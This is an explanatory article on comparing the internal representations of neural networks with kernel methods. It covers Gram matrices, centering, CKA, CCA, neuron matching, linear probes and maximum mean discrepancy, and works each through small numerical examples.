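# Comparing neural network representations with kernel-based distances

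## Activations, kernels and the problem of comparing two networks

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons, and the last layer gives the answer. Training adjusts the network's weights until the answers are good. Nobody specifies what the earlier layers, called hidden layers, should output, so two networks that give the same answers can differ a great deal inside. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) wanted to know whether networks of one design learn similar things from different random starting weights, which layers correspond across different designs, and how much the training data matter. Answering these questions requires a way to compare the hidden layers' outputs in one network with those in another. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in their survey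 *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call such a comparison representational similarity and distinguish it from functional similarity, which concerns only the networks' final outputs.

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two vectors are. Kernel methods compare networks using these scores instead of the raw neuron values. The best-known measures are maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions of activations, and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Researchers also pair up individual neurons (neuron matching) or train small linear models on the activations (linear probes).

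### What a hidden layer produces

A fully connected hidden layer turns an input vector x into h = g(Wx + b). Each neuron uses its row of the weight matrix W to take a weighted sum of the inputs, adds its bias (an entry of b) and applies a fixed nonlinear function g. A common choice of g is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias 1, given the input (3, 4), computes 2·3 − 1·4 + 1 = 3, which ReLU leaves unchanged.

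The values of all the layer's neurons for one input form a vector, the representation of that input at that layer. Stacking the vectors for n inputs gives the activation matrix X, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Some layers, such as those of image networks, output a grid of numbers, which one can flatten into a vector before stacking.

A layer of two ReLU neurons can illustrate most of what follows. It outputs (5, 0) for input A, (0, 5) for input B and (10, 10) for input C, so its activation matrix has three rows, one per input, and two columns, one per neuron.

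### Why subtraction fails

Subtracting one activation matrix from another is an unreliable way to compare two layers. If one layer has two neurons and the other has five hundred, the matrices have different shapes and can't be subtracted. Even when the widths match, the result depends on the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary. For example, if the next layer computes 2h₁ + 3h₂ from the toy layer, swapping the two neurons along with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. But the activation matrix now has the rows (0, 5), (5, 0) and (10, 10), and subtracting it from the original leaves (5, −5), (−5, 5) and (0, 0), which is a large difference for two networks that compute the same function.

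*Interfaces and Modules* (2026), a paper on treating network weights as data, notes that a network with hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L has at least n₁! × … × n_L! such relabellings. For two hidden layers of ten neurons each, that is about 13 trillion.

Reordering is only one of the changes that leave a network's function intact. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the others, and which ones apply depends on the nonlinearity:

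- With tanh, an S-shaped function for which g(−z) = −g(z), one can flip the sign of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together.
- With ReLU, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c.
- With no nonlinearity at all, any invertible matrix can act on the hidden layer, provided that the next layer's weights absorb its inverse.

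The last kind of freedom also exists in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. An attention head uses inner products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, to determine which parts of a text to draw on. Applying any invertible matrix to the queries and a compensating one to the keys leaves every inner product unchanged, so the individual coordinates of a query have no fixed meaning.

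Training also introduces differences between networks. It begins from random weights, so neuron 17 in one run need not play the same role as neuron 17 in the next. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained ReLU networks with just two hidden neurons on XOR, the task of answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Even at this size, different random starting weights led to six distinct solutions.

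### Kernels and Gram matrices

One way out is to stop comparing neurons and compare pairs of inputs. Whatever the neurons' order, one can ask of each network whether it responds to A more as it responds to B or as it responds to C. The kernel k(x, y) puts a number on that. Two kernels matter most here. The linear kernel is the ordinary inner product,

k(x, y) = x·y,

and the Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−||x − y||²/2σ²).

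The Gaussian kernel equals 1 when the two vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. The kernel is near 1 when the distance between the vectors is much smaller than σ, and near 0 when the distance is several times σ.

A similarity function k is a kernel if it is symmetric and, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of all the terms cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016), the standard review of this mathematics, explains that every kernel has a feature map φ, a rule that sends each vector to a point in some feature space, such that k(x, y) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y). For example, on vectors with two entries, the kernel k(x, y) = (x·y)² has the feature map φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are now the entries of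 x. For x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), computing the kernel directly gives (3 + 2)² = 25, and taking the inner product of the features gives 9 + 4 + 12 = 25. The direct computation never constructs the features, so it also works for the Gaussian kernel, whose feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

The Gram matrix K contains the kernel value Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair of inputs. With n inputs, K is n × n whatever the width of the layer, so layers of two and five hundred neurons give matrices of the same size, with rows and columns that refer to the same inputs. For the linear kernel, K = XXᵀ. Theiss and colleagues point out that this product is a sum with one term per neuron, so reordering the neurons does not change it.

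Rotations cannot change it either. Turn the plane of the toy layer's activations by about 53 degrees, which sends (u, v) to (0.6u − 0.8v, 0.8u + 0.6v):

| Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| B | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| C | (10, 10) | (−2, 14) |

All six neuron values have changed. The kernel values have not. The inner product of A and C was 5·10 + 0·10 = 50 and is now 3·(−2) + 4·14 = 50. The squared distance between A and C was 25 + 100 = 125 and is now 25 + 100 again. The other pairs come out the same way, so one table serves for both versions of the layer:

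| Pair | Linear kernel | Squared distance | Gaussian kernel, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| B and B | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| C and C | 200 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 50 | 0.368 |
| A and C | 50 | 125 | 0.082 |
| B and C | 50 | 125 | 0.082 |

Rotating the activations changes neither the linear nor the Gaussian kernel matrix. A rotation multiplies the activation matrix X by a matrix Q with QQᵀ = I, so the new linear Gram matrix is XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The Gaussian kernel depends only on distances, which are also unchanged because ||x − y||² = x·x − 2x·y + y·y consists of inner products.

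### Which differences a comparison should ignore

A measure is invariant to a change in the representation if that change doesn't affect its result. Rotation invariance doesn't exactly match the changes that preserve a network's function, because some rotations alter the function and some changes that preserve it are not rotations.

Invariance to rotation is too permissive in one respect. The rotated toy layer contains −4 and −2, which no ReLU neuron can output, so the rotation is not a symmetry of that network. Kornblith and colleagues defend the invariance for two other reasons. Rotations, in the broad sense that includes reflections, cover every reordering of the neurons. Also, if the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussian draws, training on rotated activations follows the same distribution of paths as training on the originals.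 The invariance is unsuitable when a researcher cares about the axes. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright", where a rotation would destroy the axis's meaning.

Comparing Gram matrices can also be too strict, because networks that compute the same function can have different ones. Doubling the incoming weights of the first toy neuron and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes, but the activations become (10, 0), (0, 5) and (20, 10), and the inner product of A and C rises from 50 to 200. Copying a neuron and splitting its outgoing weight between the copies has a similar effect, as does adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero. Theiss and colleagues prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes affects the activations only by reordering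 neurons or by scaling, duplicating or adding them in these ways. The last three can alter the Gram matrix.

A measure that ignores every invertible linear map would also ignore rescaling, but Kornblith and colleagues prove that it can't distinguish between representations with linearly independent activation vectors when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Some invertible map turns any such representation into any other, so the measure must give them all the same score. This is a practical problem for wide layers. They also argue that the discarded information is worth keeping, since the directions in which activations vary most tend to agree across training runs. That seems a good reason to ignore only rotations, though doing so doesn't solve the rescaling problem.

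### Centering

Adding the same constant to a neuron's output for every input doesn't affect how the layer distinguishes the inputs, but it changes the inner products between their activations. Centering removes the constant. For the linear kernel, this means subtracting the mean of each column of X from that column. Both columns in the toy example have mean 5, so the centered activations are (0, −5), (−5, 0) and (5, 5), and the inner product of A and C drops from 50 to −25. A and C looked alike before centering mainly because they lay on the same side of the origin, even though they lie on opposite sides of the average response.

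For other kernels, the goal is to subtract the mean in feature space, where the vectors may have infinitely many components. The Gram matrix is enough to do this without computing the vectors. Centering subtracts the mean of row i and the mean of row j from each entry Kᵢⱼ, then adds back the mean of the whole matrix. For A and C in the toy example, that gives 50 − 25 − 100 + 50 = −25, as before. The centered Gram matrix is HKH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ is the centering matrix and 11ᵀ is an n × n matrix of ones, and each row of HKH sums to zero.

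Adding the same vector to every activation does not change the Gaussian kernel, because the kernel depends only on the distances between activations. Centering still changes the kernel's Gram matrix, because it subtracts the mean in feature space rather than the mean activation.

### From single activations to whole distributions

Gram matrices describe how a layer arranges particular inputs. To study how the layer's activations are distributed overall, including where they cluster, how far they spread and whether they have outliers, we can use the kernel to map the entire distribution to a single point in a feature space.

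Fix one argument of the kernel at an activation x and let the other vary. The result, written k(x, ·), is a function. For the Gaussian kernel it is a smooth bump of height 1 with its peak at x. Now take all weighted sums of such functions, together with the limits of sequences of them. These make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. "Hilbert space" means that its members, though they are functions, have lengths, angles and distances like ordinary vectors, and that the space has no gaps. The inner product of the functions k(x, ·) and k(y, ·) is k(x, y), so k(x, ·) can serve as the feature vector φ(x). "Reproducing" refers to the rule

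f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩,

which holds for every function f in the space: the inner product of f with the bump at x gives back the value of f at x.

The mean embedding of a distribution is the average of these feature vectors. With Gaussian bumps, one places a bump on every activation and averages them, which yields a tall hill where activations crowd together and low ground where they are rare. For a distribution P, and for a sample x₁, …, xₙ from it, the definitions are

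μ_P = E[k(X, ·)] and μ̂_P = (1/n)(k(x₁, ·) + … + k(xₙ, ·)),

where X stands for a random activation drawn from P and E for the average over such draws. The reproducing rule carries over to averages: the mean of f(X) under P equals ⟨f, μ_P⟩ for every f in the RKHS. One point in the space thus holds the average of every function the space contains.

The kernel determines how much information about the distribution the mean embedding retains. Suppose one neuron always outputs 0 and another outputs −1 and 1 equally often. With the linear kernel, the embedding retains only the mean, which is 0 for both neurons, so their embeddings are identical. With the Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the embeddings differ: at zero, the constant neuron's has height 1 and the other's has height exp(−1/2), about 0.61. A polynomial kernel of degree two retains more than the linear kernel but less than the Gaussian. *A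 Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) notes that it cannot separate two distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in the weight of their tails.

A kernel is characteristic if its mean embedding determines the distribution, so that μ_P = μ_Q only when P = Q. Muandet and colleagues list the Gaussian kernel as characteristic for every positive bandwidth, and the linear and polynomial kernels as not characteristic. This guarantee applies to whole distributions, but a researcher has only samples. If σ is 10 instead of 1, the embeddings in the last example have heights of 1 and 0.995 at zero. They still differ, but noise in a small sample could easily hide a gap of that size.

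The mean embedding also depends on the coordinate system, unlike the Gram matrix. Under the linear kernel, the mean embedding of the toy activations is their mean, (5, 5). The rotation changes it to (−1, 7) but leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. Two layers of different widths have activations in spaces of different dimension, so their mean embeddings belong to different function spaces and no distance between them is defined. Comparing mean embeddings therefore makes sense only when both sets of activations share a coordinate system. Comparing Gram matrices does not require this, but it does require the same inputs in the same order.

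### Where the tools came from

The theorem that every kernel has exactly one RKHS dates from 1950, but its use for comparing samples is much more recent. *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) proposed the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of whether two variables depend on each other. The 2012 paper by Gretton and colleagues combined work from 2006 and 2007 on a related problem, deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. It applied its tests to data from neuroscience and bioinformatics and to merging databases.

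Neuroscientists had meanwhile run into the same correspondence problem. A model of the visual system has units, a brain scan has voxels (small cubes of tissue), and nobody knows which unit corresponds to which voxel. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues described this problem in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Their method represents each brain region or model by a table of distances between its responses to a set of stimuli, then compares the tables. According to *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), such a table shows which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasizes and which it plays down.

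In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues joined the two lines of work. They took the idea of comparing tables of similarities from neuroscience, applied it to two neural networks instead of a network and a brain, and showed that the comparison reduces to HSIC when the similarities are inner products. They recommended a normalized version, CKA, which had already appeared in research on kernel learning in 2002 and 2012.

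## Choosing between neuron matching, linear probes and kernel comparison

CKA is one of several ways to compare two networks, and the choice depends on what the researcher wants to know. If two networks both classify images of dogs and wolves, neuron matching can show whether a neuron that responds to pointed ears in one has a counterpart in the other. A linear probe can show whether a layer's activations reveal a chosen property, such as snow in the background. A kernel comparison can show whether the similarities between photographs are the same in both networks, for example whether both represent a husky as more like a wolf than like a poodle. With mean embeddings, it can also show whether two sets of activations have the same overall distribution.

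### Matching individual neurons

Neuron matching begins by running the same inputs through both networks. For each pair of neurons, one from each network, the Pearson correlation between their columns in the activation matrices measures how similarly they respond. The correlation subtracts each neuron's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so it doesn't change if a neuron's activations are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive number.

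The toy layer and its rotated version can serve as the two networks. The original neurons respond to inputs A, B and C with (5, 0, 10) and (0, 5, 10), and the rotated ones with (3, −4, −2) and (4, 3, 14). The correlations are:

| | Rotated neuron 1 | Rotated neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original neuron 1 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Original neuron 2 | −0.69 | 0.82 |

If we match each original neuron to the rotated neuron it correlates with most, both are matched to rotated neuron 2, and the average correlation is 0.86. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) calls this semi-matching. A one-to-one matching uses each neuron only once and maximizes the total correlation. Pairing the neurons in order gives 0.28 + 0.82 = 1.10, while crossing them gives 0.90 − 0.69 = 0.21. The best matching therefore pairs them in order, with an average of 0.55, even though this separates original neuron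 1 from its closest counterpart. Finding the best pairing is an assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve without trying every possibility.

If the second network had differed only in the order of the two neurons, matching would have given two correlations of 1. The swapped and rotated layers have the same Gram matrix, so a kernel comparison gives the same result for both.

Li and colleagues trained four image networks with the same design, starting from different random weights. Each network classified 58.6% to 58.9% of the test photographs correctly. They then looked for matching units between two of the networks, layer by layer. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

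A unit may have no close match even when the other network represents the same information. If one network uses six units to represent faces and the other uses five, a one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated unit. To test for this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that favoured using few units. Fairly good predictions took an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Small groups of units therefore seemed to carry similar information, although the individual units differed. Predictions for the three later layers were poor, and the researchers could not explain why.

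In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), Wang, Hu and colleagues defined two groups of neurons as matching if weighted sums of the neurons in either group can reproduce every neuron in the other, up to a relative error ε. To find the largest match between two layers, their algorithm starts with all the neurons in both, removes any that the remaining neurons in the other layer can't reproduce, and repeats until there are none left to remove. In most convolutional layers very few neurons matched, and in deep networks almost none did. More neurons matched in layers near the input and output, but even there the researchers found few small matching groups.

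This test is demanding because, with ε = 0.5, the other group must account for at least 75% of a neuron's squared activation, and each removal leaves fewer neurons to reproduce the rest. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks had really learned different things or the measure was a poor one. CKA later succeeded in finding corresponding layers, which suggests that the measure was at least part of the problem.

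### Neurons that recur across language models

More recently, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) looked for shared neurons in five copies of GPT-2, an early language model, that differed only in their random starting weights. The study correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the others over 100 million tokens (words or fragments of words).

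When a neuron has tens of thousands of possible partners, its best correlation will be fairly high by chance. To get a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after applying a random, approximately rotational map to each layer of the other copies. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, a little over 1%, compared with about 4% in the small model. These shares depend on the cutoff, and the researchers say there is no principled way to choose it.

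The neurons that did qualify were usually easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter, one to whether the previous token contained a comma, and another to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages. It also found that switching these neurons off made the models' predictions significantly worse.

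### Soft matching for layers of different widths

One-to-one matching requires layers of equal width. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, removed this restriction by allowing a neuron to split its match among several partners. If the layers have N and M neurons, a matching plan assigns a weight Pᵢⱼ ≥ 0 to each pair of neurons. The weights for each neuron in the first layer sum to 1/N, and those for each neuron in the second sum to 1/M. With xᵢ and yⱼ as the neurons' columns of activations, the soft matching distance is

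d(X, Y) = √(min over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ||xᵢ − yⱼ||²).

This is a transport problem, in which P describes how to move one layer's neurons onto the other's at the lowest cost. When the columns have mean zero and length 1, this plan also maximizes the weighted average correlation, which gives a similarity score. When the layers have equal width, the best plan is the one-to-one matching.

For example, suppose we match the toy layer to a three-neuron layer that contains two copies of neuron 1 and one of neuron 2. Each toy neuron sends out a total weight of 1/2, and each neuron in the wider layer receives 1/3. Neuron 1 sends all its weight to its two copies, which together still need 1/6. Neuron 2 sends 1/3 to its own copy and the remaining 1/6 to a copy of neuron 1, whose correlation with neuron 2 is 0.5. The score is 1/2 + 1/3 + (1/6)(0.5), or about 0.92. It is below 1 because the two layers contain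 the same response patterns in different proportions.

Semi-matching would give a perfect score here, and it makes wide layers look similar to almost everything. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with two three-neuron networks that have nothing in common and a six-neuron network that contains a match for every neuron in both. Semi-matching gives each small network a score of 1 against the large one, which suggests that the small networks resemble each other. Soft matching gives each a score of 0.5. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends soft matching to whole networks by jointly matching layers to layers and neurons to neurons, even when the networks differ in depth.

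### Reading out a chosen property with a linear probe

A linear probe requires labeled data and can be applied to a single network. To find out whether a layer represents snow, a researcher labels photographs "snow" or "no snow", runs them through the network without changing its weights, and trains a linear classifier on the layer's activations. For an activation vector h, the classifier computes w·h + b and predicts "snow" if the result is positive. The researcher then measures its accuracy on photographs not used to train the classifier. To compare two layers, the researcher trains a probe on each, using the same photographs and labels.

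Kornblith and colleagues used probes on image networks that they had made deeper by repeating layers. In the shallower networks, probes for the image's class became more accurate from layer to layer. In a network with eight times the original depth, probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through. That network also classified images less accurately than the original.

High probe accuracy shows that some weighted sum of the neurons predicts the label on new inputs, but the network may not use that sum. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, such as removing the direction w from the activations and checking whether the output changes. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is missing, either. If the label is the XOR of two on-off neurons, the activations determine it completely, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right.

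Two layers can also tie on one label and differ in everything else. Suppose that two layers respond to four animals as follows:

| Input | Layer P | Layer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Small cat | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Large cat | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Small dog | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Large dog | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 separates cats from dogs perfectly in both layers. But layer Q contains no information about size, so a probe for size would be perfect on P and at chance on Q. The linear kernel shows this difference without labels, because the inner product of the two cats is 0 in layer P and 1 in layer Q.

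Two different representations can tie on a linear probe because the probe's output depends only on w·h, the dot product of its weights w and the activations h. Changing h in a direction at right angles to w doesn't affect the output, so in a layer of 500 neurons the activations can vary freely in 499 dimensions. One remedy is to test many labels, and some kernel distances, covered later, do this for a whole family of prediction tasks at once.

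### Measures that ignore every invertible linear map

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares weighted sums of neurons and needs no labels. It finds the weights w and v that maximize the correlation between Xw and Yv, where X and Y are the two layers' activation matrices. It then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with those already found, until it has one correlation for each neuron in the narrower layer. The average of these correlations can serve as a similarity score.

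Applying an invertible linear map to a layer changes the weights needed to produce a given weighted sum of its neurons, but not which sums are possible, so it leaves the CCA score unchanged. In the toy layer, this invariance makes the score useless. After centering, the two neurons' columns are (0, −5, 5) and (−5, 0, 5). The responses (a, b, c) of any centered neuron sum to zero, so they equal −b/5 times the first column plus −a/5 times the second. CCA therefore gives a perfect score against any other layer, even one that responds to A, B and C at random.

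The theorem of Kornblith and colleagues mentioned earlier extends this problem to every measure with the same invariance. Let X and Y be activation matrices for n inputs and p neurons, with p at least n, and suppose that the rows of each matrix are linearly independent. Let s be a similarity measure for which s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z) for every invertible matrix A and every third representation Z. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z). The proof builds a map that turns X into Y:

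1. The n rows of X are independent vectors in a space of p dimensions. Add p − n further rows, independent of these and of each other, to get an invertible p × p matrix X′. If p = n, there is nothing to add.
2. Extend Y to an invertible matrix Y′ in the same way.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. As a product of invertible matrices, A is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
4. The top n rows of this equation are XA = Y.
5. Therefore s(Y, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z).

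For instance, suppose layer X responds to two inputs with (1, 0) and (0, 1), and layer Y responds to them with (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). The two responses are orthogonal in X and nearly identical in Y. But the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) is invertible and maps X to Y, so a measure that is invariant to invertible linear transformations has to give both layers the same score against any third layer.

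Using more inputs than neurons solves this problem, but it can require a great many inputs. The first convolutional layer in the networks of Li and colleagues outputs 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 numbers per image, so after flattening, more than 290,400 images would be needed. The theorem's conditions also cause a problem for linear probes. If the rows of X are linearly independent, the equation Xw = y has a solution for any list of labels y, including random ones. A probe can then fit its training data perfectly even when the labels are unrelated to the representation, so only its accuracy on new inputs is informative.

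Researchers have modified CCA to make it more robust. Singular vector CCA first discards the directions in which the activations vary least. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of a layer's activations. Both lose some of CCA's invariance because their scores depend on how strongly each direction varies.

With plenty of inputs, a measure that ignores linear maps can still be the right choice. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so two layers that allow the same sums give it the same information. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, rescaled the neurons of pretrained image networks without changing the networks' outputs at all. None of the eight similarity measures that returned a result fully ignored the change, although plain CCA in principle would. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*,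 studied linear autoencoders, which have no nonlinearities and learn to reconstruct their input. They prove that the training procedure determines whether distances between inputs agree across runs, because the final layer can undo an invertible map of the hidden one. A kernel comparison could therefore show a difference between two such networks even if they carry the same information.

### What ignoring rotations costs

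Ignoring rotations is a smaller concession, but a kernel comparison still discards what individual neurons respond to. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) raise this point about CKA, CCA and related methods in neuroscience in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They ask whether the tuning of individual neurons is arbitrary, as researchers who use only these methods have to assume.

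Khosla and Williams argue that a nonlinearity such as ReLU sets the neuron axes apart from other directions because it acts on each neuron separately. If the toy activations are the values just before a ReLU, the ReLU leaves the original values unchanged, since none is negative. It changes the rotated ones to (3, 4), (0, 3) and (0, 14), which raises the inner product of A and B from 0 to 12. The two layers' Gram matrices, which were identical before the ReLU, therefore differ after it.

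Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether a trained network could adapt to such a rotation. They took an image network with 92% accuracy and applied a random rotation just before the first layer's nonlinearity. They froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same for each later layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations. The error rose about as much as when they gave the frozen layers random weights.

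The axes clearly matter within a network, but a comparison depends on whether different networks share them. Khosla and Williams gradually rotated the activations of one image network and measured how well its neurons still matched those of another. The soft matching score fell as the rotation increased, whether the networks differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training data. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models, matching each unit to its best partner. A full random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25, and the score fell in all 12 pairs of models, an effect that a kernel comparison would have missed.

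The main reply is that the effect is small. de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that best aligns two models, and the models' own axes gave a much worse alignment. Brown and colleagues found that widening a network up to 32 times barely improved the match between neurons in separately trained copies. At most widths, trained networks even matched each other less well than untrained networks did. This is compatible with the results of Khosla and Williams, who compared trained networks with rotated versions of themselves, not with untrained networks. If most neurons have no close counterpart, a method that requires matching them will give low scores even to networks that arrange their inputs similarly.

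*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a theoretical reply. If an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) turns one ReLU network's values into another's at two adjacent layers, both measured before the nonlinearity, then the neurons match one to one, up to rescaling. Each ReLU neuron puts a bend in the next layer's response where its input crosses zero. The map can't remove a bend, so the other network must have one in the same place, and only a neuron that crosses zero for the same inputs can produce it. An exact kernel match at both layers would also be enough, because layers with equal centered linear Gram matrices differ only by a rotation and a shift, which together form an affine map.

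The theorem covers only neurons that the task requires. If a task requires 300 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, the theorem guarantees a match for just 30% of the layer. Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions for approximate matches, but the guarantee is strongest for networks in which the task requires every neuron.

On this evidence, ignoring rotations seems reasonable when comparing how two networks arrange their inputs. But a claim about single neurons, for example that an explanation of a neuron in one network also applies to its counterpart in another, requires neuron matching, ideally with a randomly rotated copy as the baseline. The table lists the options, with separate rows for the two kinds of kernel comparison.

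| Method | Question | Required data | Changes it ignores | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron matching by correlation | Do single neurons have counterparts? | The same inputs for both networks | Reordering neurons; shifting a neuron or rescaling it by a positive factor | Information that the networks divide differently among their neurons |
| Linear probe | Does a weighted sum of neurons predict a chosen label? | Labelled inputs, some held back for testing | Any invertible linear map, if training doesn't penalize large weights | Everything unrelated to the label, and labels encoded nonlinearly |
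| CCA | Do two layers offer the same weighted sums? | The same inputs for both networks, and many more inputs than neurons | Any invertible linear map | How strongly the activations vary in each direction |
| Kernel comparison of centered Gram matrices | Do two layers arrange the inputs alike? | The same inputs for both networks | Rotations, including reordering neurons; constant shifts | What single neurons respond to |
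| Kernel comparison of mean embeddings | Do two sets of activations have the same distribution? | Two samples in one coordinate system, from the same or different inputs | The order of the inputs | Which input produced which activation |

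## Comparing two sets of activations in one shared space

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions of activations are. For example, a researcher might run a thousand daylight photographs and a thousand night photographs through the same layer to test whether the layer's activations differ overall. The photographs don't have to be paired, and the two sets can have different sizes.

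### Definition and estimators

Let P and Q be the two distributions of activations, with mean embeddings μ_P and μ_Q in the RKHS of a kernel k. MMD is the distance between these two points:

MMD(P, Q) = ||μ_P − μ_Q||.

The embeddings may have infinitely many components, but kernel values are enough to compute the distance. Expanding the square, as for ordinary vectors, gives

MMD² = ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩.

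In the last term, μ_P is the average of k(X, ·) over activations X from P, and μ_Q is the average of k(Y, ·) over activations Y from Q. The inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products, and the inner product of k(X, ·) and k(Y, ·) is k(X, Y). So ⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩ = E k(X, Y). The same step turns ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ into E k(X, X′), where X′ is a second, independent draw from P. Treating Q likewise gives

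MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y).

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions of activations, P and Q, is the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between them. If P and Q are the same distribution, all three averages are equal and MMD is zero. With a characteristic kernel such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only in that case.

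With the linear kernel, MMD is the distance between the two mean activations. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this distance to measure how far fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) moves a language model's hidden states. The distance would not detect a change that spreads the activations out but leaves their mean unchanged.

In practice a researcher has samples x₁, …, xₙ and y₁, …, yₘ, and Gretton and colleagues give two ways to estimate MMD² from them. The biased estimator replaces each expectation with an average over all pairs:

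MMD²_b = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

This is the squared distance between the two sample embeddings, so it is never negative. But the first two sums include each activation's similarity to itself, which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel, so the estimate is too high on average. The unbiased estimator leaves out the i = j terms from those two sums and divides by n(n − 1) and m(m − 1) instead. Its average over repeated samples is the true MMD², so it can be negative when the true value is at or near zero.

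### A worked example

Suppose that a neuron outputs 0 and 1 for two daylight photographs and 2 and 3 for two night photographs. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, activations at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 have kernel values 1, 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011. The biased estimate takes three averages:

- Within the daylight set: (1 + 0.607 + 0.607 + 1)/4 = 0.803.
- Within the night set: also 0.803, because the distances are the same.
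- Between the sets: (0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135)/4 = 0.222.

So MMD²_b = 0.803 + 0.803 − 2·0.222 = 1.16, and MMD is about 1.08. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² can be at most 2, because kernel values lie between 0 and 1. Leaving out the self-similarities lowers each within-set average to 0.607 and gives an unbiased estimate of 0.77 for MMD².

### The function that best tells the two sets apart

The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from a second definition. Suppose we look for a function f whose average over P exceeds its average over Q by as much as possible. Multiplying f by a large number would make the difference as big as we like, so the search covers only functions in the RKHS with norm at most 1. By the reproducing rule, the difference between the averages is

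E f(X) − E f(Y) = ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩.

The inner product of μ_P − μ_Q with a vector of length at most 1 is largest when that vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q. The inner product then equals ||μ_P − μ_Q||, which is the MMD.

Gretton and colleagues call the best f the witness function. We estimate it by averaging the Gaussian bumps centered on the first set, subtracting the average of those centered on the second, and rescaling the result to norm 1. In the example, its values are 0.68 and 0.40 at the daylight activations 0 and 1, and −0.40 and −0.68 at the night activations 2 and 3. Its averages over the two sets are 0.54 and −0.54, which differ by 1.08, as before.

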